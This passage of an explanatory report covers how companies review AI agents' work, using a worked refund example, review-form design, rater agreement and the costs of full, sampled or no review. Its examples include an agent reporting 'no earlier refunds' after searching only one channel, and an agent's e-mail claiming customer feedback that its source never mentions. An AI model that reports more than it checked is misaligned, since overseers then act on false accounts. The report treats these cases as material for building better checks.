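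| An error message disappears or loses its cause | 5 | For two days an alert reported only "Bad Gateway", although the cause was a used-up quota at a model provider |
| A failure becomes false content | 4 | The invented platform crisis |
| Someone omits a necessary step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days while the diagnostic tools returned empty results |

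The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file whose name had a special function. Because the file was no longer empty, the system instructed the model to reply with a short code if nothing needed attention, and then deleted that code from outgoing messages. The user received no replies, although every component worked as designed.

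A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures, for instance because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. The system's 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks showed no problem during most of the incidents. Wu later examined the first 15 incidents and found that the automated audits, as they stood before each one, would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check the thing that failed. With the checks added afterwards, the audits would at least partly block a recurrence in 13 of the 15 cases.

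Some of the checks had never worked. For months, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code, so they always passed. Wu found this by deliberately introducing a fault that one of the checks should have caught. A company can test its own controls the same way, for example by entering a duplicate refund in a test copy of the payment system and seeing whether the duplicate check flags it.

The 70% figure is weak evidence that reading the output is enough, because the owner knew what the digests should look like and saw new ones every day. That gave him several chances to notice a failure that lasted for days, whereas someone who reviews a refund normally sees that customer's case once. Many of Wu's failures also affected whole messages or jobs, while a wrong refund can differ from a correct one by a single figure.

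The study also covers only one system, whose owner was unusually attentive. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the paper, classified the incidents without independent checks. Failures that nobody had discovered by the end of the study are missing, so the longest silent failures may have lasted more than 60 days. The study makes tests look less effective than they are, because failures that tests caught early never became silent incidents.

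### What the reviewer has to open

Besides the output, a reviewer of agent work needs the source documents, the records that the agent changed and a log of its steps.

For a refund, the *source documents* include the customer's message, the order, the delivery record and the policy. The reviewer should open them in the systems where the company keeps them, because the agent's log contains only what its tools returned. This check exposes wrong, invented and outdated data, but it exposes omitted records only if the reviewer searches for them without reusing the agent's query. Sources can also change after the agent reads them. If a customer cancels a return at noon, a refund the agent approved at ten may still have been correct at the time. The reviewer needs the time of each change, or a saved copy of what the source contained when the agent acted.

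The *changed records* show what the agent did rather than what it reported. They include the entry in the payment system, the e-mail the customer received and any update to the stock count. The reviewer should look at the whole record, since the agent may have changed something it didn't mention or repeated an action someone had already taken.

The log should contain every tool call with the exact request, the response and the time. The software that runs the agent should write it, because an agent's own account of its work can repeat the errors in its output. A reviewer can use the log to check which filters a query used, whether the agent opened the documents it cites, and whether the final text leaves out any failed steps.

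Empty results in the log need particular care. During Wu's 60-day backup failure, the operating system had denied the diagnostic tools access to the drive, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. If the refund agent's search for earlier claims returns nothing, the log should show whether there were no claims or the agent lacked permission to see them.

A reviewer with limited time can start with the sources and the changed records, which are usually enough to show whether the outcome is right. The reviewer also needs the log when the outcome depends on a search or a calculation, and only the log shows when a wrong method happened to give the right result.

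All of these checks start from a finished case, so they miss requests that the agent never handled. One job in Wu's system never ran because nobody had completed the last step of scheduling it, and it left no log. The company can find such gaps by comparing the list of incoming requests with the list of cases the agent has settled or passed on. Somebody then has to look into any request missing from the second list.

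### A refund that reads well and is wrong

Suppose a customer returns a $200 coffee machine and asks for a refund by e-mail. The agent writes in its case note that the machine came back 12 days after delivery, within the 30-day limit, and that the warehouse has confirmed its arrival. It adds that the order had no earlier refund and that it has paid $200 to the customer's card. The customer receives a polite e-mail stating the same amount.

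But the customer had also phoned two days earlier, and an employee had already refunded the $200. The agent had searched only for refunds requested online, so it missed this one. The table shows how a reviewer works through the case.

| What the reviewer opens | What the reviewer finds | Is the error visible? |
|---|---|---|
| The case note and the e-mail | A valid reason and the same amount in both | No |
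| The customer's message, the order, the delivery record and the policy | The correct price and dates, and a return that qualifies | No |
| The payment the agent made | $200 to the right card | No |
| All payments and refunds on the order | Two refunds of $200 | Yes |
| The log of steps | A search limited to online refunds, with no results | Yes, if the reviewer knows that employees also refund by phone |

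A reviewer who checked the agent's decision against the policy and then confirmed the payment would have passed this case. The full payment history shows that the decision was wrong. According to the log, the agent looked for earlier refunds in only one place but reported that there were none. If it uses the same search in every case, other customers may also have received two refunds. The company can find them by listing all recent orders with more than one refund.

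## Writing the review form

Two reviewers could see the same evidence about the coffee machine and record different results. One might fail the case because the customer received $400 for a $200 machine. The other might pass it because the return qualified and the agent had no record of the phone call. The company's measured error rate would then depend partly on who did the reviewing. A review form reduces this problem by stating what to check and what counts as an error.

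Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Their agreement depends heavily on how the form words its criteria. Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that "high quality" leaves the standard to each reviewer. A more usable rule is that an output passes if it does everything requested, violates no stated constraint and makes only claims that the record supports.

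### Choosing the unit

A company can count errors per field, document, case or run, where a run includes every step the agent took. Suppose six of 200 refund cases have a wrong outcome. Some of the six have several wrong fields, and in four other cases the agent used a faulty method but reached the right outcome.

| Unit | Number reviewed | Number with an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field (five per case) | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
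| Document (the e-mail to the customer) | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Case | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Whole run | 200 | 10 | 5% |

The gap can be much larger for complex work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on investment banking tasks, most with more than 100 pass-or-fail criteria. The best model, GPT-5.4, met just over half of the criteria, but only 2% of its deliverables met all the criteria that bankers considered critical. The agent programs that Weng and colleagues examined met 37% of individual requirements, but very few of their model calls met all of them.

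The refund company should count cases, because the $200 cost of an escaped error is per case. Reviewers can still record each field to show where the errors are.

### When several outputs are acceptable

Many e-mails could correctly explain the same refund, so a reviewer shouldn't require a match with a model answer. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after fixes to the test and a switch to less restrictive agent software.

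A company can settle some conventions in advance. Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a set of house standards on matters such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, and graded the spreadsheets against them. Where no convention is needed, the form can state only what must be true. For example, any polite e-mail passes if it gives the right decision, amount and next step.

Work can meet every written criterion and still be poor. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on freelance projects and found that detailed criteria were often insufficient, particularly for design. Their evaluators instead judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Lau and colleagues, however, added more criteria because bankers who assessed files freely named very different flaws in the same files. Refunds suit specific checks because they follow a written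 policy, but a final question about what an experienced employee would have done can catch cases like the fourth "empty parcel" claim.

Design guidance from Microsoft recommends starting with checks that reviewers would score alike and leaving style preferences for later. It also recommends deferring checks for problems that aren't visible in the output. Deferring those checks would be a mistake for refunds, since it would exclude the search for earlier payments that exposed the double refund.

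The review form needs a separate rule for a right result reached by a wrong method. In its rules for reviewing federal payments, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2021) classes a payment as "technically improper" if the right person got the right amount but the agency broke a law or regulation in paying it. The agency has no money to recover, but it has to review the requirement it failed to follow. The refund company can likewise record a faulty method as a minor error, so that someone corrects the agent's instructions.

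### Pass or fail, or a score

A score can hide a serious failure when the output gets many small things right. Under Poeltl and colleagues' scoring system, an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would generally score about 50%. Lau and colleagues note that in banking, even a score above 95 doesn't guarantee that a file is fit to send to a client.

People also use scales differently. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored instruction packages for medical research agents, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average. Jarmak adds that a five-point scale makes it easy to treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

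Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the customer's problem but fails to pay the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Several pass-or-fail checks can show which parts the agent got right without an overall score. A score is better when the decision depends on degree, such as how much editing a report needs, and the form describes each level with examples.

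### Error codes and severity

The form should record what went wrong as an error code and how much it matters as a severity level. The codes can come from the table of error types, but they should describe what a reviewer can see, since the reviewer may have to guess the cause. If one mistake leads to several others, the reviewer needs a rule for choosing the main code. OMB tells agencies to find the point at which a payment turned from proper to improper. By the same rule, if the refund agent opened the wrong order, the main code is "wrong order", even if the amount and the e-mail are wrong too.

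Lau and colleagues gave each criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, from "nice to have" to "critical", and added up the weights of the criteria the agent met. In such a total, meeting ten "nice to have" criteria can offset failing a critical one. Limiting the number of failures separately at each level of importance avoids this. To pass in MBABench-2.0, a workbook needed correct answers and could violate at most one criterion at the most important level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the least important.

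Poeltl and colleagues set these limits partly to allow for false alarms. When experts checked the automated grader, it had wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria that a workbook met. With 109 criteria, a perfect workbook would get about two false alarms. If the rule allowed none, only 14% of perfect workbooks would pass, compared with about 95% under these limits.

A company also needs a tolerated error rate across all cases. In the federal rules, OMB leaves this decision to an agency's senior management, who have to consider whether more controls would undermine the programme's purpose. The refund company might set these limits:

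| Severity | Meaning | Tolerated share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The company pays twice, pays the wrong person or reveals a customer's data to someone else | 0.1% |
| Major | The decision is wrong, the amount is wrong by more than $5, or the customer could act on false information | 1.5% |
| Minor | The outcome is right or within $5, but the agent cites the wrong rule or uses a faulty method | 5% |

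Only critical and major errors count towards the company's error rate. The agent's rate is 3%, above the combined limit of 1.6%. Reviewers correct every error they find, even when the rate is within the limits.

### When the reviewer can't tell

A reviewer who has to choose between pass and fail will guess when the evidence is missing, for instance because a courier has deleted the delivery record. OMB has a category for "unknown" payments, which agencies report separately from improper ones but add to them when they compare the total with the legal limits.

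Suppose reviewers fail 5 of 200 cases and can't judge another 8. If the reviewers made no mistakes, between 2.5% and 6.5% of the cases are faulty. Leaving out the 8 cases gives 2.6%, but this assumes that errors are as common in them as in the rest. They may be more common, since the agent may also have lacked the evidence that the reviewers needed. To discourage overuse of the "can't judge" option, the form should require the reviewer to name the missing evidence and the person who will look for it.

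### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To test a form, two reviewers can use it on the same cases without seeing each other's results. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who pass almost everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the rate at which the two would agree if each failed the same number of cases as before, but chose them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers check 200 refund cases:

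| | Reviewer B passes | Reviewer B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A passes | 190 | 4 |
| Reviewer A fails | 4 | 2 |

The two reviewers agree on 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. Each fails 3% of cases, so by chance both would pass a case 94.09% of the time (0.97 × 0.97) and both would fail it 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03). Expected agreement is therefore 94.18%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or 0.31. Between them, the reviewers fail ten different cases, but both fail only two of these. If they had never failed the same case, they would still have agreed on 94% of all cases.

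The same problem affects published agreement rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent's work was acceptable in only 2.5% of projects. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that kappa is unstable when errors are rare. The two refund reviewers each marked six cases as failures and agreed on two of them. If they had agreed on three, kappa would have been 0.48, and if they had agreed on one, it would have been 0.14. Kappa is undefined if both reviewers pass every case.

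Some researchers therefore prefer Gwet's AC1, which calculates expected agreement differently. It comes to 0.96 for the refund reviewers. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked mostly correct AI output, and kappa fell to zero for some tasks despite high agreement. The study relies on AC1 to show that their judgments were consistent. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) instead considers kappa less misleading than raw agreement. It compares the failures of two companies' AI systems and finds 95.1% agreement but a kappa of 0.29.

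An AC1 of 0.96 makes agreement look too strong for a review meant to find rare errors, since the reviewers disagreed on eight of the ten suspected errors. The company should keep the full table of counts along with any single measure of agreement.

### Adjudication and calibration

In adjudication, a third person decides the cases on which reviewers disagree. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had two investment bankers judge agents' work independently. A senior reviewer then resolved their disagreements and corrected other judgments where necessary. Jarmak recommends keeping the original judgments, the final decision and the version of the form, because deciding one case doesn't clarify an unclear rule.

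Calibration sessions clarify the rule itself. Reviewers judge the same cases separately, discuss where they differed, rewrite the unclear parts of the form and try again with new cases. For example, two reviewers may disagree about whether the 30-day refund period starts when a neighbour accepts the parcel. The manager who owns the policy decides, and the reviewers add the decision to the form.

A random set of cases will contain few errors to discuss. Jarmak suggests a deliberate mix, for example 40 routine cases, 40 borderline ones and 40 with known defects. This mix is useful for training reviewers, but its raw error rate doesn't measure how often the agent usually makes errors, and its kappa isn't comparable with one from random cases. Reviewers may also agree because they share a misunderstanding, so someone who knows the policy should check some of the cases they agreed on.

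### How well experts agree

The bankers in the study by Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of 2,464 pass-or-fail criteria, with a kappa of 0.82. About a third of the criteria were unmet, so chance agreement was much lower than in the refund example. Bankers who graded similar work for Lau and colleagues agreed 84.6% of the time, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.82.

Agreement was lower on broader questions. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time, although they spent over an hour on the average comparison. The two experts in *MedSkillAudit* gave the same overall grade in 37.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.27, but they had no shared examples to calibrate against. Calibration may not be enough, though. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated people's skills in conversations and reached kappas of only 0.45 to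 0.64 after several rounds of it.

The studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from how broad the question is. But the banking results show that specialists can agree well on complex work when each check is narrow.

### The lowest error rate a review can measure

Disagreement matters most when errors are rare. The two refund reviewers disagreed on 4% of cases, more than the 3% error rate they were trying to measure. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had the same problem with scores. Its two experts' scores differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of agent differed by only 0.39 points.

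False alarms limit how low an error rate a review can measure. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors but also fail 1% of correct cases. If the true error rate is 3%, they will fail about 3.4% of cases (0.8 × 3% + 1% × 97%). If the agent makes no errors, they will still fail 1% of cases. The company can correct for false alarms only if it knows how common they are. If the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, a measured rate of 1.5% could mean a true error rate of about 1.3% or none at all.

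Having a second person check every failed case would remove most false alarms. In a sample of 200 cases, this would take about seven extra reviews and cost $28. The second check wouldn't find errors that the first reviewer missed.

### A form for refund cases

The form below is filled in for the coffee machine case. The reviewer reads the customer's message and the policy before the agent's explanation, and marks each check as pass, fail or unable to tell.

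| Case details | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case, form version, reviewer, date | 48213, version 3, reviewer A, 12 May |
| Sources opened | Message, order, delivery record, policy, all payments on the order, log |

| Check | Pass if | Severity of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The policy in force supports it, given all earlier refunds | Major, or critical for a double payment or wrong recipient | Fail, critical |
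| Amount | It equals the price of the returned items minus fees and earlier refunds | Major above $5, otherwise minor | Fail, major: $200 paid, $0 due |
| Policy cited | The rule exists, is current and covers this item | Minor | Pass |
| Message to the customer | It answers every request and gives the decision, amount and next step as they appear in the records. Any polite wording passes | Major if the customer could act on false information, otherwise minor | Pass |
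| Record changed | The payment, case and stock records show each action once, with no other changes | Critical for a double payment or wrong recipient, otherwise major | Fail, critical: two refunds |
| Anything else | The method was sound, and an experienced employee would have handled the case in the same way | Reviewer decides and explains | Fail, minor: the agent searched only online refunds |

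| Overall result | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case result: *fail* for any critical or major error; otherwise *unable to tell* if evidence for a check is missing; otherwise *pass* | Fail |
| Highest severity | Critical |
| Main error code: 1 misread request or policy; 2 wrong customer, order or item; 3 wrong calculation; 4 part of the request missing; 5 earlier action missed; 6 invented or outdated fact; 7 report differs from action; 8 technical failure; 9 other | 5 |
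| Missing evidence, and who will look for it | None |
| Second reviewer's result | Fail |
| Adjudicator's decision and reason, if the reviewers disagree | Not needed |
| Correction, and who will make it | Recover $200; payments team |

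## Rules, full review or a sample: comparing the costs

The refund company's completed review forms show an error rate of about 3%. Whether it should review all 2,000 cases a week, some of them or none depends on what reviews and uncaught errors cost. The same calculation can help it decide whether to use an agent at all, or whether rule-based automation would be cheaper.

### The cost of one output

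The average cost of an output is:

cost per output = running cost + s·k + p·(1 − s·d)·L + upkeep

The running cost covers the model and the computers. Upkeep is the cost of changing and retesting the system over a period, divided by the number of outputs in that period. The review rate, s, is the share of outputs that a person reviews, and each review costs k. The error rate is p, and the catch rate, d, is the share of errors in reviewed outputs that reviewers catch. L is the loss from each error that isn't caught. If the company picks outputs for review at random, reviewers catch a share s·d of all errors.

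For the refund agent, k is $4, p is 3%, d is 80% and L is $200. If the company reviews 10% of cases, reviews cost an average of $0.40 per case. Since 92% of errors escape, escaped errors cost 0.03 × 0.92 × $200, or $5.52 per case. The total is $5.92 per case, or $11,840 a week, before running costs and upkeep.

L is only the extra cost of an error that escapes review, so the cost of correcting a caught error doesn't affect the choice of review rate. That correction cost matters when comparing two systems with different error rates, but the refund example treats it as negligible.

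### The break-even error rate

Reviewing one more case costs k and saves p·d·L on average, so review pays when the error rate p is above k/(d·L). For the refund agent, this break-even rate is $4 / (0.8 × $200), or 2.5%. If reviewers caught every error, it would be 2%.

The table gives the weekly cost of reviews and escaped errors for 2,000 cases.

| Error rate | No review | 10% reviewed | All reviewed |
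|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 | $4,480 | $8,800 |
| 2% | $8,000 | $8,160 | $9,600 |
| 2.5% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3% | $12,000 | $11,840 | $10,400 |
| 5% | $20,000 | $19,200 | $12,000 |

At the agent's 3% error rate, full review saves $1,600 a week compared with no review. But 3% is close to the break-even rate, so small changes in the other figures can reverse the result. If reviewers caught only half the errors, the break-even rate would be 4% and full review would lose money.

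Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for fields that software reads from financial documents, but uses a separate error rate for reviewed fields, which can include reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose refund reviewers wrongly change a correct case in 0.5% of reviews, at a loss of $200 each time. This adds $1 to the average cost of a review and raises the break-even rate to 3.1%.

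The loss from an escaped error is usually the hardest figure to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Michel Baudin's blog, 2017) calls this kind of formula logically sound but notes that much of the loss is damage to the company's reputation. A company can solve for the break-even value of L instead of choosing an exact figure. At a 3% error rate and an 80% catch rate, full review pays if an escaped error costs more than $4 / (0.03 × 0.8), or about $167. Managers then only have to judge whether the true loss is above or below that amount. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends a similar figure for judging AI tools, the cost per extra error at which a tool stops being worth using.

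### Deming's all-or-none rule

Reviewing 10% of cases is never the cheapest choice in the table. Each additional review changes the cost by the same amount, so the cost is lowest with either no review or full review. At exactly the break-even rate, every review rate costs the same.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied this reasoning to factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part. Inspecting every part is cheapest if the share of bad parts is above this ratio, and inspecting none is cheapest if it is below. The ratio is the break-even rate for an inspector who catches every bad part.

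In one of the book's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each integrated circuit, when 0.015% were bad and a repair cost $30. Testing would have broken even if 1% were bad, so it wasted nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking would have broken even if one transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was one in 1,000, so the store should have checked them all.

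In 1985, Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems, compared the rule with several manufacturing cases. Practice in these cases matched the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming aimed to improve a process until it no longer needed full inspection, but several of these processes went a long time without reaching that point.

The rule depends on a stable error rate. Deming called a process stable, or "in statistical control", when its results vary only randomly around a constant level. He argues in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that without this stability a manufacturer can't rationally predict its quality or costs.

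The rule can also fail when losses aren't proportional to the number of errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes such a case in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. From October 2027, a state will have to pay part of the benefits itself if at least 6% of the money it issues is overpaid or underpaid. The charge starts at 5% of total benefits, so a state that issues $2 billion would owe $100 million at an error rate of 6% and nothing at 5.9%. A state slightly above the limit might do best to review just enough cases to get below it. Reviewing only some cases may also be cheapest if each additional reviewer costs more to hire or catches fewer errors than the last.

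### When the error rate is unknown or may change

A company that has just started using an agent doesn't know the agent's error rate, and an update can change a rate the company has already measured. In either case, a random sample is worth paying for because it provides an estimate of the current rate, even if reviewing everything or nothing would be cheaper if the rate were known.

Suppose the refund company thinks its new agent's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Full review would cost $8,800 or $12,000 a week, an average of $10,400. With no review, the average would be $12,000. If the company knew the rate, it would review nothing at 1% and everything at 5%, for an average of $8,000. Knowing the rate would therefore save an average of $2,400 a week compared with full review.

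A random sample of 200 cases would usually be enough to tell whether the error rate is 1% or 5%, since reviewers would notice about 2 errors at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher. If the rate is 1%, reviewing the sample costs $800 and prevents $320 of losses, for a net cost of $480. If the rate is 5%, the review prevents $1,600 of losses, twice what it costs.

The same reasoning supports continuing to sample an agent whose error rate is below break-even. At an error rate of 2%, reviewing 200 cases a week costs $160 more than reviewing none. But if an update raises the error rate to 6%, the company loses $24,000 a week without review, compared with $12,800 under full review. Discovering the change one week sooner saves $11,200, enough to cover the sample's extra cost for 70 weeks.

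SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" under Deming's rule still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable. Without such checks, a company may mistake a lack of reported errors for a lack of errors. Deming mentions a company that reduced its recorded defects by removing eight of its ten inspectors, and says this works until customers start returning faulty goods.

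Acting on the wrong error rate can waste a lot of time. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked nine figures in short financial briefs. Its instructions set the time to look up a figure at 3 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time overall when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the reviewer had the true rate, it checked either all the figures or none in 96% of reviews, and it switched between the two near the break-even rate.

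In another part of the test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Based on the times given in its instructions, the false information saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of losses. The reviewer was a single model that followed the arithmetic in its instructions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for people.

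A sample stops few errors itself, as the earlier example of 200 random reviews showed. Michel Baudin's blog gives a more extreme example, a supplier with three bad parts in its last million. A delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no bad ones, and inspecting 260 of them raises that chance only to 99.7%.

### Applying the rule to each kind of case

An average error rate of 3% can include both cases that need full review and cases that don't. The company can divide its cases into strata, groups that it samples and judges separately because their risks differ. It has to define the strata by something it knows before the review, such as the amount or the type of goods.

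Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 weekly refund cases are simple, with one item, no discount and no dispute. The agent gets 1% of these wrong, or 12 cases. The other 800 are harder, and it gets 6% of them wrong, or 48 cases. The error rate is below the break-even rate of 2.5% for simple cases and above it for harder ones. Reviewing only the harder cases costs $3,200 and leaves 21.6 errors a week on average, which cost $4,320. The total is $7,520, compared with $10,400 for reviewing everything and $12,000 for reviewing nothing. The company would still review a small random sample of the simple cases to find out if their error rate rises.

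Errors can also cost more in some strata than in others. The break-even rate is 0.5% for refunds on expensive items if a mistake costs the company $1,000, and 20% for small refunds if a mistake costs $25. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* likewise concludes that a single confidence threshold isn't generally the best choice for documents when errors in some fields cause more damage than in others or some fields are harder to review.

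### Irreversible actions and legal requirements

The formula applies only if catching an error prevents the loss, and a review after the agent has acted may come too late for that. Suppose the agent sends money to the wrong person and the company can usually recover only a quarter of it. Catching the error afterwards saves $50 instead of $200, and the break-even rate rises from 2.5% to 10%. Approval before payment would still save the full $200, but the review cost would have to include the cost of making customers wait.

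*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts an agent's actions by their impact and whether they can be reversed. The agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk actions if its operators know about them, but it needs explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. The guidance recommends enforcing these limits in software outside the agent. It also recommends a time limit on each approval request, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

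The refund agent might not need approval to correct an address in the company's own records, but it would need approval to send a payment to a new bank account. A company may require approval for such actions even when the error rate is below the calculated break-even rate, because a single very large loss can matter more than the average loss.

For some decisions, the law requires human involvement whatever the error rate. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a refund on a $40 shirt would probably not have a significant enough effect. There are exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract,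 but the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

A token approval isn't enough under these rules. Under guidance from European data-protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so a company should check the version in force.

Other laws cover particular industries. In California, a law in force since January 2025 allows health insurers to use AI when they assess requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified health professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. An insurer could let software approve requests and send every proposed refusal to a professional, who would have to review it before the decision. The refusals would then be a stratum with a 100% review rate.

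### A script and an agent doing the same job

The cost formula also applies to rule-based automation, which usually costs less to run and makes fewer unpredictable errors than an agent, but may need more upkeep. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) built and compared a script that followed fixed steps and an agent that decided where to click and what to type. The task was to download patients' mammography and ultrasound reports from a laboratory's website, which a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand.

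Both systems processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Each time, they had to download 71 reports and ignore duplicates and other documents.

| Measure | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, both rounds | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Required reports collected, first round | 100% | 92.96% |
| Required reports collected, second round | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong or duplicate downloads, both rounds | 5 | 11 |
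| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the correct answers were the same. Schulz and colleagues don't know why. A company that tested the agent only in the second round would have concluded that it finds every report.

The script also made five wrong downloads, all because it read the wrong part of the page or read the page before it had finished loading. After the researchers corrected the script, they saw no further errors of this kind.

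The agent cost $0.157 more per report. At $4 a review, checking about one report in 25 would cost as much as this difference. But checking that a file is the right report may take much less time than reviewing a refund. If it took 30 seconds at the same hourly rate, each check would cost $0.33, and the company could check almost half the reports for the same money.

Errors may also matter more than running costs. Across the 142 reports required over the two rounds, the agent made 16 errors and the script made 5. If an error costs more than about $2 to fix, the agent's 11 extra errors cost more than its extra computing.

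The results may not hold for other agents. Schulz and colleagues used a small model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a more capable one might make fewer errors at a higher price. They tested only one website, and its layout didn't change during the study. The stable layout favoured the script, since an agent's main expected advantage is that it can adapt when a page changes.

### Upkeep and the cases that rules can't handle

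Schulz and colleagues counted only infrastructure and model costs, so the $0.030 leaves out the work of writing and maintaining the script. When a website changes its layout, a script may stop working until a programmer repairs it. A repair that takes eight hours at $60 an hour would cost $480, which equals the difference in running cost for about 3,060 reports.

The cost of such repairs matters less at higher volume. For the specialist's 71 reports, the script saves about $11 in running costs, far less than one repair costs. At 2,000 cases a week, the same saving per case would total $314 a week and cover a repair in about a week and a half.

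An agent needs upkeep, as a script does. If the refund policy changes, both will apply the old policy until somebody updates the script or the agent's instructions. After a change to the agent's model or instructions, the company also has to measure the error rate again, which costs $800 for a sample of 200 refund cases.

Some cases don't suit rules because a programmer can't anticipate every form they might take. A script can calculate whether a return is within 30 days of delivery, but it can't reliably work out what a customer wants from a long e-mail about two orders and a damaged parcel. If the company uses only rules, employees have to handle such cases, so the cost of rules should include their pay.

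### Combining rules with an agent

A mixed design uses rules for fixed steps and an agent for steps that require interpretation. An early example from research is *ProAgent* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023), in which the language model GPT-4 writes a workflow and places agents only where they are needed. One type of agent processes information, for instance by writing a report, and the other chooses which branch of the workflow to follow.

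In the paper's demonstration, ordinary code reads a list of a company's product lines. An agent decides whether each line serves consumers or businesses. For consumer products, code posts the profit to a chat channel. For business products, another agent writes an e-mail with an analysis for the manager, and code sends it.

A reviewer of such a workflow can focus on the agents' steps. In the demonstration, the agent wrote in an e-mail about a business product that customer feedback was "overwhelmingly positive", but the description printed in the paper doesn't mention any feedback.

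The agent that Schulz and colleagues built was partly rule-based. It navigated the website on its own, but ordinary code filtered the exams by date and keyword, downloaded the files and checked for duplicates. The team recommends using ordinary code for critical steps because it leaves less for the model to interpret and uses fewer tokens.

In the refund workflow, code could find the order, list earlier refunds from all channels, count the days since delivery and calculate the amount. The agent would read the customer's message and match it to the items and the policy. Code would then block any payment that exceeds what the company still owes on the order. That block would have prevented the double refund on the coffee machine because it wouldn't depend on where the agent had searched.

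The company could also use a rules-only script for simple cases and send harder ones to the agent. The table compares the weekly cost of four arrangements, using the strata above and more invented figures. The agent costs $0.20 per case to run, and the script costs $0.03. The script gets 0.5% of the simple cases wrong. An employee takes 15 minutes to handle a harder case, which costs $10, and gets 2% of these cases wrong.

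| Arrangement | Running cost and employees' handling time | Review | Escaped errors | Total before upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for all cases, all reviewed | $400 | $8,000 | $2,400 | $10,800 |
| Agent for all cases, only harder ones reviewed | $400 | $3,200 | $4,320 | $7,920 |
| Rules for simple cases, employees for harder ones | $8,036 | $0 | $4,400 | $12,436 |
| Rules for simple cases, agent for harder ones with full review | $196 | $3,200 | $3,120 | $6,516 |

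The last arrangement costs $1,404 a week less than the second, so it is worth choosing if the extra upkeep of the rules costs less than that. At $60 an hour, the saving would pay for about 23 hours of programming a week. Most of it, $1,200, comes from the script's lower error rate on simple cases rather than its lower running cost.

An AI system can also write the rules. In the IBM study described earlier, Wrenn and colleagues had models write fixed workflows for $0.008 to $0.20 each. A person can then review the workflow instead of a share of its outputs. If two hours of expert review cost $120 and the workflow handles 2,000 cases a week, the review costs $0.06 per case when spread over the first week alone. The review has to cover what the workflow does as well as its format.

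### What checking and repairing AI work has cost

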